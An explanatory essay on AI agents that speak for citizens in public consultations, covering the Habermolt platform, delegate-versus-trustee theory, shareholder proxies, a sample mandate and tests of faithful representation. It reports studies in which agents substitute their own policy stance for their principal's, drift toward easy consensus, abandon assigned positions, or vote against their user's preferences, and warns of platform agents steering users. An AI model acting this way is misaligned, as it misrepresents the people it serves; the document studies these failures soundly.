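# How faithfully AI agents represent citizens in public consultations

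## AI agents that speak for citizens

In a public consultation, a public body asks people for their views before it decides. Town councils hold consultations on roads and school closures, and ministries hold them on draft laws. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, ranks consultation between information and engagement as a level of citizen participation. Information, the lowest level, flows one way, from government to citizens. In a consultation, the government defines the issue, supplies the relevant facts, hears what people think and tells them afterwards what came of it. In engagement, citizens also help set the agenda.

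Some consultations only collect answers, while others ask participants to deliberate, which means giving each other reasons and perhaps changing their minds. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) summarizes the theory behind deliberation, which holds that a collective decision gets its legitimacy from the quality of the reasoning that led to it rather than from adding up preferences. But deliberation is slow. A few dozen people in a room can manage it over several weekends, whereas an online comment period can take in thousands of people, who mostly never read each other's comments.

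An AI agent is software that carries out a chain of actions with little supervision, such as reading a proposal, writing a comment and casting a vote. Most current agents run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The person an agent acts for is its principal, a term from law and economics, where a lawyer's principal is the client. An AI representative is an agent that takes part in a consultation on behalf of one identified person.

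An invented town wants to redesign Mill Street, a shopping street with flats above the shops. The council must decide how many of the 40 parking spaces to keep, whether to build a protected cycle lane, how many trees to plant, and when delivery vans may stop. Vera is 74, walks with a frame, and depends on the disabled parking bay outside her door. Colin runs the hardware shop and needs deliveries before ten in the morning. Marta cycles to school with two children and wants the lane. None of them will give up a weekend to take part in a consultation, and the council will decide anyway.

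### Mediators, simulated citizens and representatives

The council could use AI in this consultation in very different roles. An AI mediator helps participants deliberate but doesn't speak for any of them. Polis, an open-source platform, has participants vote on one another's short statements and maps the resulting clusters of opinion. The Habermas Machine drafts statements that a group might agree on. An AI mediator can process far more text than a human facilitator, but Vera, Colin and Marta still have to write something, read what comes back, and return when the discussion moves on.

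A simulated citizen is an AI persona that imitates a person or a group, with no real person directing or correcting it. For example, the council could have a language model answer a hundred times as a 74-year-old woman with limited mobility, then count the answers. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys mention several young companies that build "digital twins" of individuals and whole populations to predict their behaviour. Simulation is cheap and in principle reaches everybody, but Vera would never learn that the council had used it.

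Vera supplies the material for her AI representative herself. The agent takes part while she is elsewhere, and she can inspect and overrule what it did. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement AI-delegated deliberation and present it as a way to combine the reach of simulation with the human correction that mediation keeps.

An AI agent is a citizen's representative, rather than a simulation of her, if she controls it, though the technology may be identical. Suppose a polling firm gives a language model the transcript of an interview with Vera, then keeps the result and queries it. The firm has a simulated Vera, however accurate. The same agent would be her representative if she could direct and correct it. A high score for predicting her answers therefore doesn't settle which of the two she has, and Low and Duys acknowledge that an agent can model a person's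 preferences accurately and still have no authority to act on them. An agent can also stop being a representative, because, they warn, agents end up reflecting the company that built the underlying model if people never come back to correct them.

*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) makes a similar distinction between AI that assists a group and AI that represents one of its members. It also analyses how people strategically choose what to reveal to their own agents. Colin, for example, could get by with 25 parking spaces, but he may tell his agent that he needs all 40 because he expects the others to bargain him down. If the agent repeats his words exactly, it will pass on an exaggeration.

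### One contribution through Habermolt

Two software engineers, Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, built Habermolt during a research fellowship in 2026. They describe it as the first public platform for AI-delegated deliberation. Suppose the Mill Street consultation ran on it.

Vera's agent begins by interviewing her. It saves what it judges worth keeping in a memory, a free-text document that it brings to every deliberation it joins. (Users who already run their own agent can connect that instead.) What the agent learns depends heavily on the questions it asks. Low and Duys give an example from a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s, in which a parent leans toward a ban when asked about children's mental health online but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Similarly, an agent that opened by asking Vera about speeding cars might well form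 a different picture of her views from one that opened with parking.

Vera can then send the agent to the Mill Street deliberation, in which case it first interviews her in depth about the street and updates its memory. The agent can also join on its own, without Vera being present or knowing about it. Each user sets a "heartbeat", the interval at which the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it rates its memory of the user as sufficient.

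Either way, the agent writes an opinion, which is a short text on how Vera would see the matter. Low and colleagues insist that the agents have no perspectives of their own and that the opinion serves only to convey the user's.

Next, the agents rank candidate statements, which are proposed common positions. Every agent has access to all the opinions and may add a statement if it finds an important view missing. Suppose there are three statements: one for keeping most of the parking, one for building the cycle lane and protecting the disabled bays, and one about trees. Vera's agent ranks them, as does everyone else's. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, then picks the winner, which remains the group's consensus statement until something changes.

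The deliberation has no rounds and no automatic end, so its result can change at any time. If Colin's agent adds a fourth statement on Thursday, the platform inserts it in the middle of Vera's existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Her agent can move it up or down at a later heartbeat, but until then it sits in a position that neither she nor her agent chose. The middle is a sensible neutral default for most statements, but it is quite wrong for one she would oppose, such as a proposal to abolish her parking bay.

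Vera can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking and any statement her agent wrote, and the platform then recomputes the result. A weekly email prompts her to review what the agent did in her absence. A language model compares each action she has not yet reviewed with the stored memory and scores the risk that the action misrepresents her. The email opens with the riskiest action and links to the page where she can correct it. This check can miss errors in the memory itself. If the interview went wrong and the memory records that Vera no longer needs the bay, an opinion that gives up the bay matches the memory and will probably score as safe.

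When Low and colleagues wrote in May 2026, Habermolt had accumulated 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. That is about fifteen opinions per agent, and the appeal of using agents is that few people would write fifteen submissions themselves. Habermolt is still a small experiment on the open web. Low and Duys observe that people don't check their agent when the outcome changes nothing for them, so Habermolt is better evidence of how the system works than of how people would behave if a decision affected their own street.

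### From mobile agents to language models

The idea is about twenty years old. In *A role-based mobile-agent approach to support e-democracy*, Cabri, Ferrari and Leonardi (2005) proposed using mobile agents, programs that can move from one computer to another, to build software that would help people with political acts such as attending conventions and voting for a candidate. Their concern was engineering, and they expected that agents able to take on ready-made roles would save developers work and make the applications more flexible.

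*Digital Processes and Democratic Theory* (Hilbert, 2007) makes a more ambitious proposal. In "deliberationware democracy", the last and most futuristic of its eight scenarios, software agents feed every opinion that citizens express into a system that mediates between them and looks for a common will. Hilbert wanted this to work without delegation or representation, so his agents are precursors of the mediator more than of Vera's agent. He also recognized that whoever designs the deliberationware would have a great deal of power.

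The idea of one agent per voter appears clearly in Grandi (2018). *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* argued for "voting avatars" that debate and vote for each citizen, as a response to low turnout. When Madrid let residents vote electronically on renovation projects for one of its main squares, only 8% of those eligible took part. Grandi illustrates the avatar with a short story about Sylvia, who ignores her daily political agenda on most mornings. Her avatar follows the debates and learns from her emails, her social media and the votes she casts herself. One evening she discovers that it has suggested voting against extra visas for refugees from the Mars colonies, because of some dubious sources she had looked at out of curiosity. She corrects it in a five-minute conversation. A real agent could make the same mistake, because what a person reads is poor evidence of what she believes.

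In the same year, César Hidalgo gave the idea its best-known name, "augmented democracy", in a TED talk. His website of the same name defines it as the use of digital twins to let people take part directly in many democratic decisions. Voters would no longer have to choose between whole party programmes, because software would consider each proposal separately for them.

These designs lacked a way to get a citizen's views into the machine. Grandi expected to need compact formal representations of preferences and large personal datasets that were hard to build. Language models can work directly with ordinary prose from both citizens and governments, and *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) gives this as a main reason why they suit the purpose. The thesis includes an experiment, conducted with Grandi and Hidalgo, in which 267 volunteers chose between pairs of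 policies from Lula's and Bolsonaro's programmes for Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The researchers further trained six language models on data from half of the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from personal details such as age, education and political orientation. In most comparisons, the models beat a rule that assumed everyone sides with the candidate of their own camp. This result is encouraging about prediction, but the models were only simulations of citizens, because the volunteers neither directed nor corrected them.

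Later proposals rely more on asking citizens what they want. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt in AI Frontiers, describes an agent that votes without asking when a person's record is clear, asks when it is not, and checks in as often as its owner wants. The excerpt also raises the long-standing objection that people form political preferences by arguing, rather than having them ready for an agent to collect. An agent that does the arguing may therefore leave its owner with less of a view to represent.

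### What governments use AI for now

Governments have so far used AI mainly for tasks other than speaking for citizens. The OECD review covers 50 cases from 22 countries and groups them into nine uses: producing information, analysing contributions, translation, transcription, virtual assistance, moderation, facilitation, simulation, and designing whole participation platforms. Analysing contributions, virtual assistance and translation are the most widespread. Most adoption is ad hoc or in pilots, and OECD researchers find that local governments are ahead of national ones.

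Sense-making appeals to governments because reading consultation responses takes so much work. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and analysing one with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts three months. In a test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, its AI tool Consult identified themes well enough to speed up the analysts' review, but had difficulty detecting missing themes. Weinberg similarly worries that if 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, a summary may put them under a generic heading about community impact or omit them. A council's summary could therefore leave out Vera's parking bay even if her agent had reported it correctly.

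None of the nine types in the OECD review is representation, and the review describes no case in which an agent speaks for a citizen. The closest examples are drafting tools that help people write their own contributions. The review uses "simulation" mostly to mean pictures and scenarios. In 2023, for example, Helsinki used an image generator, UrbanistAI, with residents and local businesses to imagine new uses for three central streets that would close to cars in summer. Participants spoke for themselves and used the AI only to simulate the streets. The OECD calls existing agentic applications for participation "very limited" and mentions agents that citizens own and configure only as a future possibility. Its cases come from desk research and it does not claim that they generalise, so it may have missed a small pilot.

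The review also reports that fewer than one person in three in the OECD's 2023 trust survey expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation. This bears on Grandi's argument from turnout, since the 92% who did not vote in Madrid may have been put off by the effort of voting or by doubt that it would matter. An agent reduces only the effort, and the OECD accepts that AI tools cannot repair a weak link between participation and decisions.

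### What can go wrong on Mill Street

If the council invited agents anyway, it would have to test them for three separate failures. The most obvious is misstating a citizen's view. Suppose Vera tells her agent that she would be happy for the parking to be removed as long as she keeps her own bay, and the agent writes that she supports removing the parking. Losing the bay is a red line for her, meaning an outcome she will not accept in exchange for anything else on offer, and the agent left it out of an otherwise accurate sentence.

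Agents can also make different citizens sound alike, which researchers call homogenization. Suppose Vera wants kerb space all day for one car, and Colin wants it before ten for a lorry. If both agents ask for "a balanced street that works for everyone", the council won't learn what either of them wants. Vera and Colin might each approve the text when reading it alone, so the problem is visible only when someone compares the opinions. Low and colleagues saw signs of homogenization on Habermolt, where opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic.

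An agent's position can also drift away from its citizen's during discussion or negotiation, typically toward whatever is easy to settle. Agents can compromise on delivery hours or the number of trees, but they cannot split a parking bay. An agent that puts agreement first may give up the bay early, because it blocks the deal, and get some trees in return. Drift can also happen without open bargaining. Low and Duys compare their own ranking procedure to a popularity contest that favours bland statements nobody objects to. Vera's agent may have described her views perfectly on the first day and still drifted later, so a test has to compare what she wanted with what the agent finally accepted.

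## Deciding what the agent may say and do

Vera can fault her agent for trading away the parking bay only if she never allowed the trade. The agent's mandate is her instructions on what it may say, concede and decide, and when it must ask her. Most of the mandate is easy to write, but problems arise when something comes up that she didn't think of. Suppose that halfway through the consultation somebody proposes removing the kerbs on Mill Street, so that road and pavement become one level surface. A woman with a walking frame would no longer have a step to climb, but she would also have no kerb to keep bicycles and vans away from her. Vera has never considered the matter, and her agent still has to respond to the proposal.

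### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have argued for centuries about whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows the expressed preferences of the people who sent him, or a trustee, who follows his own understanding of what is best. Burke made the classic case for the trustee in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* in November 1774. His colleague had told the voters that their instructions ought to bind him. Burke answered that voters' wishes should carry great weight, but that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". He thought it absurd for people three hundred miles from the debate to decide the outcome before anyone had heard the arguments.

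Much of Burke's argument doesn't fit a consultation. His representative helped to decide for the whole nation, and he denied that Parliament was a congress of ambassadors, each defending an interest "as an agent and advocate" against the others. The Mill Street consultation is much closer to that congress. The council will weigh the whole town's interests, so it needs to know what Vera wants. If her agent has already balanced her interests against Colin's, the council receives a compromise and can't tell what went into it. Burke's worry about deciding before the discussion still applies, because agents will meet arguments that their citizens haven't heard. But unlike a member of Parliament, who could hardly return to Bristol to consult voters on every clause, Vera's agent can send her a message.

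Hanna Pitkin, whose 1967 book still shapes the debate, thought both sides were right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she held that a representative must really act, and that the represented person must in some sense act through him. He must act in her interest and in a way that responds to her wishes. She need not have expressed a wish on the point, but she must be capable of having one, and she must not end up objecting to what he does in her name.

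A strict delegate has no instruction about the kerbs, so it would have to ask Vera or say that she has given no view. A trustee would work out how a level surface affects her and take a position. On Pitkin's account, the agent may speak if Vera wouldn't object, but it can't be sure of that without asking her. Language models also make it tempting to predict what Vera would say and report the prediction as her view. Researchers often call an agent that does this a delegate because it tries to give her opinion rather than its own. The prediction may well be right, but the agent still has no instruction from Vera.

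In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a model exercises judgment instead. They had GPT-4o write biographies of a hundred imaginary American voters, and four models then voted on each voter's behalf. In the delegate condition, the model predicted the person's vote. In the trustee condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, and voted for the option with the higher weighted total. In one version, the model gave scores u₀ to u₅ for six successive five-year periods, and the total was u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅, so an α close to 1 counted the distant future almost as much as the present. The researchers also asked each model for its own stance, without a voter in the prompt.

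On policies that divide experts, such as immigration and the minimum wage, the models voted for their own stance more often as trustees than as delegates. Claude Sonnet's vote matched its own stance for 57% of voters when it acted as a delegate and for 72% when it acted as a trustee that weighted the long term heavily. For GPT-4o, the match rose from 63% to 83%. Most of the change came from Republican and low-income profiles. Agreement with the models' stances rose from 19% to 62% for Republican profiles and fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones.

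The trustee still has some merit. On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and fluoride in water, it raised Republican profiles' agreement with the experts from 68% to 87%. But the voters were invented, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had served them well. The models are also old by now, though I wouldn't expect newer ones to avoid the problem just because they are newer, since the larger models in the experiment shifted more than their smaller versions.

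Whether Mill Street should have more parking or more trees is a contested question of this sort, so Vera's agent should let her decide the ends, though it can still use its own judgment about means. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes a political agent for every citizen and compares it to a hired lawyer, who brings expertise to a client's cause. Each owner would decide how much freedom the agent gets. Andrew Rehfeld's refinement of the old debate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, helps to divide up that freedom. He separates whose good a representative aims at, whose judgment he relies on, and how far he responds to sanctions. Vera's agent can aim at her good alone, and it can rely on her judgment about what matters and its own about wording. It can also submit to her corrections, although she can't sanction it by voting it out of office.

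### How shareholders instruct a proxy

Company law has long allowed a shareholder who can't attend a meeting to appoint a proxy to vote there. The shareholder can give written instructions on how to vote on each motion (a directed proxy) or leave the choice to the person appointed (a discretionary proxy).

American rules keep that discretion narrow. Under the federal rule on proxy forms, which FindLaw reproduces, the form must list each matter separately, with boxes for approval, disapproval and abstention. If a shareholder marks no box for a matter, the proxy may vote on it only if the form states in bold type how the proxy will vote. The proxy may also use discretion on a short list of other matters, including some that the company learned of too late to put on the form. The authority covers one meeting. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a proxy lapses after three years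 unless it provides for a longer period.

A shareholder can usually revoke a proxy's authority. In American state law, a later-dated proxy card cancels an earlier one (Federal Register, *Universal Proxy*, 2021). Under Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, a proxy's vote normally stands unless the company receives notice before the meeting starts that the shareholder has ended the proxy's authority, so telling only the proxy is not enough.

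Most small investors now own shares through funds, and the fund manager votes for them. Proxy advisers, firms that write voting guidelines and recommend how to vote, influence many of these decisions. Since 2021 the largest managers have offered pass-through voting, which gives investors a say over their portion of a fund's shares. But *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) points out that investors mostly choose a ready-made policy designed by a proxy adviser. An investor who supports climate proposals except in her own industry will find no policy that matches her views.

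Only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's early pilot, but Vanguard (2026) now reports more than half a million participants, over six times as many as before. *Vanguard expands shareholder voting service* (Sebastian, 2026) reports that Vanguard extended the scheme to four more funds in November. American regulators have also become more relaxed about managers who don't vote themselves. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes new guidance that accepts both pass-through voting and mirror voting, in which a fund copies the split among other shareholders.

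Fulay, Demir and colleagues propose replacing the menu with an AI representative for each investor. It would learn from an interview and past choices, estimate the probability that the investor supports a proposal, and explain each vote so that the investor could correct it. The fund would weight the estimates by the size of each holding. Suppose three investors hold 40%, 35% and 25% of a fund, and their agents estimate their probabilities of support at 90%, 40% and 40%. Weighted support is 0.36 + 0.14 + 0.10, or 60%. If the fund first rounds each estimate to a yes or a no, only the largest investor counts as a yes, and support is 40%. A fund that votes all its shares with the majority would therefore support the proposal without rounding and oppose it with rounding, even though no investor chose which method to use.

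Fulay and colleagues judge such systems by how much individual detail they allow, how accurately they carry it through, how informed the preferences are, what they cost, and whether they keep investors engaged. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment. It describes the agents as delegates, yet expresses the hope that they will eventually vote as investors would with far more time and knowledge, which is close to trusteeship. One of its research suggestions could resolve this tension by having the agent show the investor the conclusion she might reach on reflection and let her accept or reject it.

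### What carries over to Mill Street

The town can borrow quite a lot from the proxy form. Vera should be able to instruct her agent issue by issue, and know in advance what it does with a blank. Its authority should cover one consultation. If she ends that authority, the council needs to hear of it as well as the agent. (Withdrawing something already submitted is harder, and needs rules of its own.)

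A shareholder's proxy votes on a motion that somebody else has drafted and that will not change during the count, whereas Vera's agent gives reasons and makes concessions. A proxy's mistake in voting affects one vote, but a bad reason given in Vera's name may persuade other people's agents, and a concession tells them how little she would settle for. They will still have that information after she corrects the concession. Company law offers little help here, because the *Companies Act 2006* lets a proxy speak at the meeting but requires the proxy to follow instructions only when voting.

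In liquid democracy, people vote directly or hand their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on along with any others received. If Vera and four neighbours delegate to Marta, and Marta delegates to the chair of her cycling club, the chair casts seven votes, including his own. Vera may never have heard of him. Germany's Pirate Party used such a system on its platform LiquidFeedback. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling et al., 2015) found that some members there accumulated a great deal of potential power, but that they often voted with the majority and did not use all their power to change results. This is mildly reassuring, but it concerns one party's activists and depended on their restraint. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz et al., 2018) showed that voters can reduce the concentration of power by naming several acceptable delegates and letting the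 system spread the votes among them.

The simplest remedy for Mill Street is to forbid agents to pass a mandate on, though this doesn't remove every form of concentration. If a thousand residents use agents built on one model, the council counts a thousand separate contributions even if the model's tendencies shaped them all. Fund managers who automatically follow the same proxy adviser create much the same problem.

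### The legal status of what an agent sends

In ordinary agency law, a person can be bound by what her agent agrees to within the authority she gave, and sometimes beyond it if she led others to believe the agent had more. Software doesn't fit this scheme well. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as its user's instrument, not as a legal agent. The British statute lets a shareholder appoint "another person" as proxy, which seems to rule out appointing the software itself. On this view, Vera's agent is a tool, and what it sends under her instructions is her own response.

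Consultation law mostly governs the authority that consults. English courts apply the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case. Under these principles, a council must consult while its plans are still open to change, give people enough information and time to respond, and conscientiously consider their responses. The principles don't prescribe who drafts a response, and residents already get help from relatives, solicitors and campaign groups. A council probably couldn't discard Vera's response just because software wrote it, although the consultation's terms might require her to confirm it.

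The council also needs a record that Vera authorised this agent for this consultation. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 federal consultation on internet regulation were fake, and many carried the names of real people who knew nothing about them. An agent that joins consultations unprompted, as agents on Habermolt can, has its user's general permission, but she may not know what it is currently saying. The council can't distinguish these cases by reading the comments.

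The law also offers Vera little remedy if the agent misrepresents her. A consultation response is not a contract, so giving up the bay in one wouldn't oblige her to do anything, but it would mislead the council about what she wants.

### Whose agent it is

A careful mandate is of little use if the agent also answers to somebody else. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish a representative, who acts for one party, from a go-between, who moves between several. They expect technology companies to build go-betweens by default, since the big platforms already have the users and want a return on the billions they have invested in AI. They warn that an agent that knows its user intimately is well placed to steer her and hard to leave. They prefer "agent advocates", which users control and which act only in users' interests. Vera needs an advocate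 for her purposes, although Burke used almost the same words to describe what a member of Parliament should not be.

On Mill Street, the council may have a conflict of interest. It would like a scheme that passes without opposition, and if it supplies the agents, it can choose their opening questions and decide how readily they compromise. Residents should therefore be free to bring their own agents. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) adds that users must be able to inspect and override an agent's picture of their preferences, restrict sensitive actions, and change provider without losing their stored data. Without that data, Vera would have to repeat every interview when she changed provider.

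Kapoor and colleagues also want public access to capable models and computing power, as well as credentials that identify an agent and the person or company responsible for it. A credential could even certify a duty of loyalty, but it couldn't guarantee loyal behaviour, and they concede that making an agent reliably loyal is "far from solved". A company that serves its users at first may later stop doing so. Many residents will probably use whatever assistant is already on their phone, which favours the big platforms. The council can at least ask who provides each agent and publish the answer.

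### A mandate for Vera

A class experiment at Stanford, described in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, suggests what a mandate must contain. Thirty students trained personal agents, which then voted on three shareholder proposals and could buy and sell votes for tokens. The students could watch but not intervene. One agent switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most, and another voted against every one of its student's preferences. The agents had mostly learned positions on separate issues, but not how strongly their students felt, what they would trade, or where they would refuse to move. The models were small and nobody valued the tokens, but even a better model couldn't follow a limit that its user never gave it.

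Vera's priority weights, the numbers that show how much each issue matters to her, would come from a separate interview. Her mandate might read as follows.

1. Topics: You may speak for me about parking, the cycle lane, trees and delivery hours on Mill Street.
2. Discretion: You may choose the wording, rank proposals and answer questions about how I use the street. Give only reasons that I have given you.
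3. Concessions: You may give up any or all of the ordinary parking spaces. You may accept the cycle lane if I can cross it safely between the disabled bay and my door. You may accept deliveries until noon, and any number of trees.
4. Red line: The disabled bay outside my door stays, at all hours. A bay round the corner does not count. Accept no plan without it, whatever else the plan offers. If every plan removes it, say that I accept none of them.
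5. Disclosure: Always say that you are an AI agent acting for me. You may say that I walk with a frame, but mention nothing else about my health. Do not volunteer what I would settle for.
6. Duty to ask: If a proposal raises something we have not discussed, or you are unsure what I would want, ask me and wait. If I have not answered by the deadline, say that I have given no view.
7. Expiry: This mandate ends when the consultation closes, or on 30 June if that is sooner. I can end it earlier, and a newer version replaces it. You may not pass it on.

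Under the sixth clause, the agent would ask Vera about the kerbs. If she is in hospital that week and can't answer, the agent would tell the council that she has no recorded view, which is less useful than an answer but true. For the fourth clause to work, the consultation software must let an agent mark a plan as unacceptable. A system that forces every agent to rank all the plans would turn her refusal into a mild preference for the least bad one. However the disclosure clause is worded, anyone who reads about the bay outside her door can work out where she lives, and Vera should know that before she agrees to the clause.

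Colin would need different terms. His agent might open by asking for 40 parking spaces, with permission to accept as few as 25 as long as his lorry can unload before ten. If he can write down both numbers and trust the agent not to reveal the lower one, he has less reason to exaggerate to it. How the agent should move between the two numbers is a question for the negotiation.

If the agent asks too often, Vera can widen the second clause after a few days, once she has seen what it asks about. Starting with wide discretion and narrowing it later is riskier, because she would first have to notice the decisions the agent had made without her.

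## Defining faithful representation so that it can be tested

Faithful representation means conveying a citizen's positions, priorities and limits as she would endorse them on reflection. An agent could obey every clause of Vera's mandate and still represent her badly, for example by writing three paragraphs about trees, which she barely cares about, and mentioning the bay in the last line. A test of faithfulness could compare the agent's words with Vera's, or it could compare the plan the consultation produces with the plan it would have produced if she had taken part herself.

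*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) argues for defining faithful representation by comparing results. Low and colleagues, who built Habermolt, describe this definition as a formal target for faithful representation. It is a good starting point but too lenient for a public consultation.

### Participants, mechanism and outcome

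Jarrett and colleagues describe every collective decision with the same parts. Each participant has preferences over the possible outcomes and a behaviour, which is how they tend to respond to what they read. A decision mechanism takes in everyone's contributions and produces the next stage, such as a draft for comment. The outcome is what the last stage produces, and each participant's payoff is a number for how much they like it.

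The participants on Mill Street are Vera, Colin, Marta and their neighbours. The mechanism could be a vote, an AI mediator that drafts statements, or a council officer using a spreadsheet. The outcome is a plan for the street. People and language models don't always respond the same way, so the same group might reach a different plan if it started again. Jarrett and colleagues therefore use expected payoffs, which are averages over many imagined runs of the process.

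### Three standards of equivalence

Suppose an agent takes Vera's place and everyone else stays. Under a cloning standard, the agent must be exactly as likely as Vera to give any reply in any situation. Under a step standard, each stage must have the same effect with the agent as with her. However a tester chooses to score a situation and the replies people give in it, the expected score after one more stage must match. Under a payoff standard, only the expected payoffs at the end must match.

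A perfect clone would pass all of these tests. Any agent that passes the step standard also passes the payoff standard, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose Vera writes curtly, her agent ends every message with "kind regards", and the mechanism ignores how messages end. The agent isn't a clone, and it fails the step standard because a tester could choose to score replies on politeness. It still passes the payoff standard, because the sign-off doesn't change what happens to anyone's street.

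Jarrett and colleagues prefer to compare payoffs mainly because nobody can reliably separate the relevant parts of a reply from the irrelevant parts beforehand. Irrelevant differences drop out if the tester compares only the final payoffs. Jarrett and colleagues also object that comparing replies one at a time doesn't show how far errors build up. Real agents only approximate a person, and a small difference in an early reply can change the draft, which changes the next round of replies.

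Their measure of representativity compares the real group's behaviour, π*, with the behaviour of the group that includes agents, π̃:

R(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω*)], E[Q(ω̃)] )

Here τ is a mechanism, Q gives the participants' payoffs, and ω* and ω̃ are the outcomes that the two groups reach under τ. E is the expected value, and L is the size of the gap. The tester runs the process with the people and then with the agents, and compares the average payoffs. The tester repeats this for every mechanism and every set of payoffs under consideration, and keeps the largest gap. Despite the name, a higher score means worse representation, and a perfect representative scores zero.

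This formula includes the payoffs of everyone in the group. If Vera's agent did as well for her as she would have done herself, but Colin lost morning deliveries that he would have kept had she taken part herself, the agent would not be equivalent to Vera. That seems right for a representative, even though Vera might not mind the difference.

### What happened when models replaced people

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from the Habermas Machine. In each episode, three to five people in Britain wrote opinions on a political question, such as whether to tax wealth above £10 million. An AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticized it in writing, and the mediator revised it. The data covered 1,662 episodes and 2,290 participants.

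The researchers trained two language models to write the criticism in a participant's place. The models had 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Each participant still wrote their own opinion, so the models replaced people at only one step. The models were given the question, the participant's opinion, the draft, and what the same person had written about other questions. Versions given only the person's demographic details predicted the real criticisms much worse. The researchers tested the models on 330 episodes whose questions and participants had not appeared in training.

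When a trained model replaced one participant, the estimated payoffs were almost the same as with the real criticism. They were also similar when trained models replaced every participant. Models without this training lowered the payoffs significantly in both cases.

A much larger language model also judged the revised statements against those produced from the real criticisms. When one person was replaced, the judge rated the results from all the models about equally, and even the untrained 1B model fell only 13% short of the best possible score. Jarrett and colleagues suspect the mediator caused this, because it tended to disregard unusual criticisms. When everyone was replaced, the untrained 1B model fell 30% short, and the trained 30B model did notably better than the others.

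So replacing one person was an easy test partly because one person had little influence. That makes the test less useful for judging whether Vera's agent represents her well, since she would contribute an unusual criticism.

A payoff can fail to reflect whether a model conveys a participant's specific concern. One participant accepted a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive the wealthy out of the country. The trained 30B model agreed with the draft and repeated the warning. The trained 1B model left out the warning and praised the draft for capturing the nuances. Yet average payoffs for trained models of both sizes stayed close to those from real criticisms.

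Nobody asked the participants whether they endorsed what the models had written or the statements that resulted. The payoffs were another model's estimates of how much each person would agree with a statement. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the strongest basis for calling anything a representative. Their formula takes the worst case over many mechanisms, but they used only one mediator, so the experiment could have missed larger gaps. They intended the models for simulation, not to stand in for people in real decisions.

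### Later tests

These models were adapted from Chinchilla, a 2022 model, and Jarrett and colleagues first presented the work at a workshop in 2023. Current models write far better criticisms, but later tests suggest that this hasn't solved the problem of replacing a whole group.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used agents to recreate 100 real groups that had discussed a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Each agent started with one participant's answer from before the discussion. Among the 45 groups where every person had spoken, 51% of the human groups reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the agent groups in the model's ordinary mode and 96% in its reasoning mode. Most agents had abandoned the answer they were supposed to hold.

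Agents can also be too stubborn. When Shao ran the same procedure on a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, the agents changed their opinions less readily than the students had. That test involved only 20 people, but it may be the better guide to Mill Street, because the Mill Street question has no correct answer either.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, built agents from the survey records of 498 people in connection with a South Korean deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's opening opinions nor how those opinions changed. In separate debates between invented citizens, many agents changed sides, but their final positions were nearly the same whether or not they could see one another's arguments. An agent may therefore change its position during a discussion without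 having seen anything that would have persuaded the citizen it represents.

These tests changed the task as well as the model, so they don't directly repeat the 2023 work. The agents also had much less information about the people they represented than a good interview would have provided. The tests are evidence against assuming that a capable model will behave in a group as the citizen it represents would, but they don't show how well a carefully briefed model could do.

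### How an outcome can hide a misreport

Suppose the council asks five residents what percentage of the Mill Street budget should go on trees. They want 10, 20, 30, 40 and 90, but the agent representing the resident who wants 90 reports 50.

If the council takes the median, the middle answer, the result is 30 either way. If it takes the mean, the agent's mistake lowers the result from 38 to 30, and the gardener loses eight points of the budget. The agent would therefore pass the payoff standard under the median and fail it under the mean, even though it made the same mistake in both cases.

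Economists like the median for this insensitivity. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) point out in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* that a voter who wants to split a budget 60/40 can pull the mean toward that split by asking for 100/0. Voters have much less to gain by exaggerating when the median is used. But the same insensitivity also hides many errors by citizens' agents.

The error can change the median too. If the other four residents had wanted 10, 20, 60 and 70, the median would have been 60 with the gardener's true answer and 50 with the agent's report. Passing the test with one group of neighbours is therefore little evidence that the agent would pass with another. The formula from Jarrett and colleagues can catch the error if the tester includes the mean among the mechanisms, but a test that runs only the council's chosen rule will miss it.

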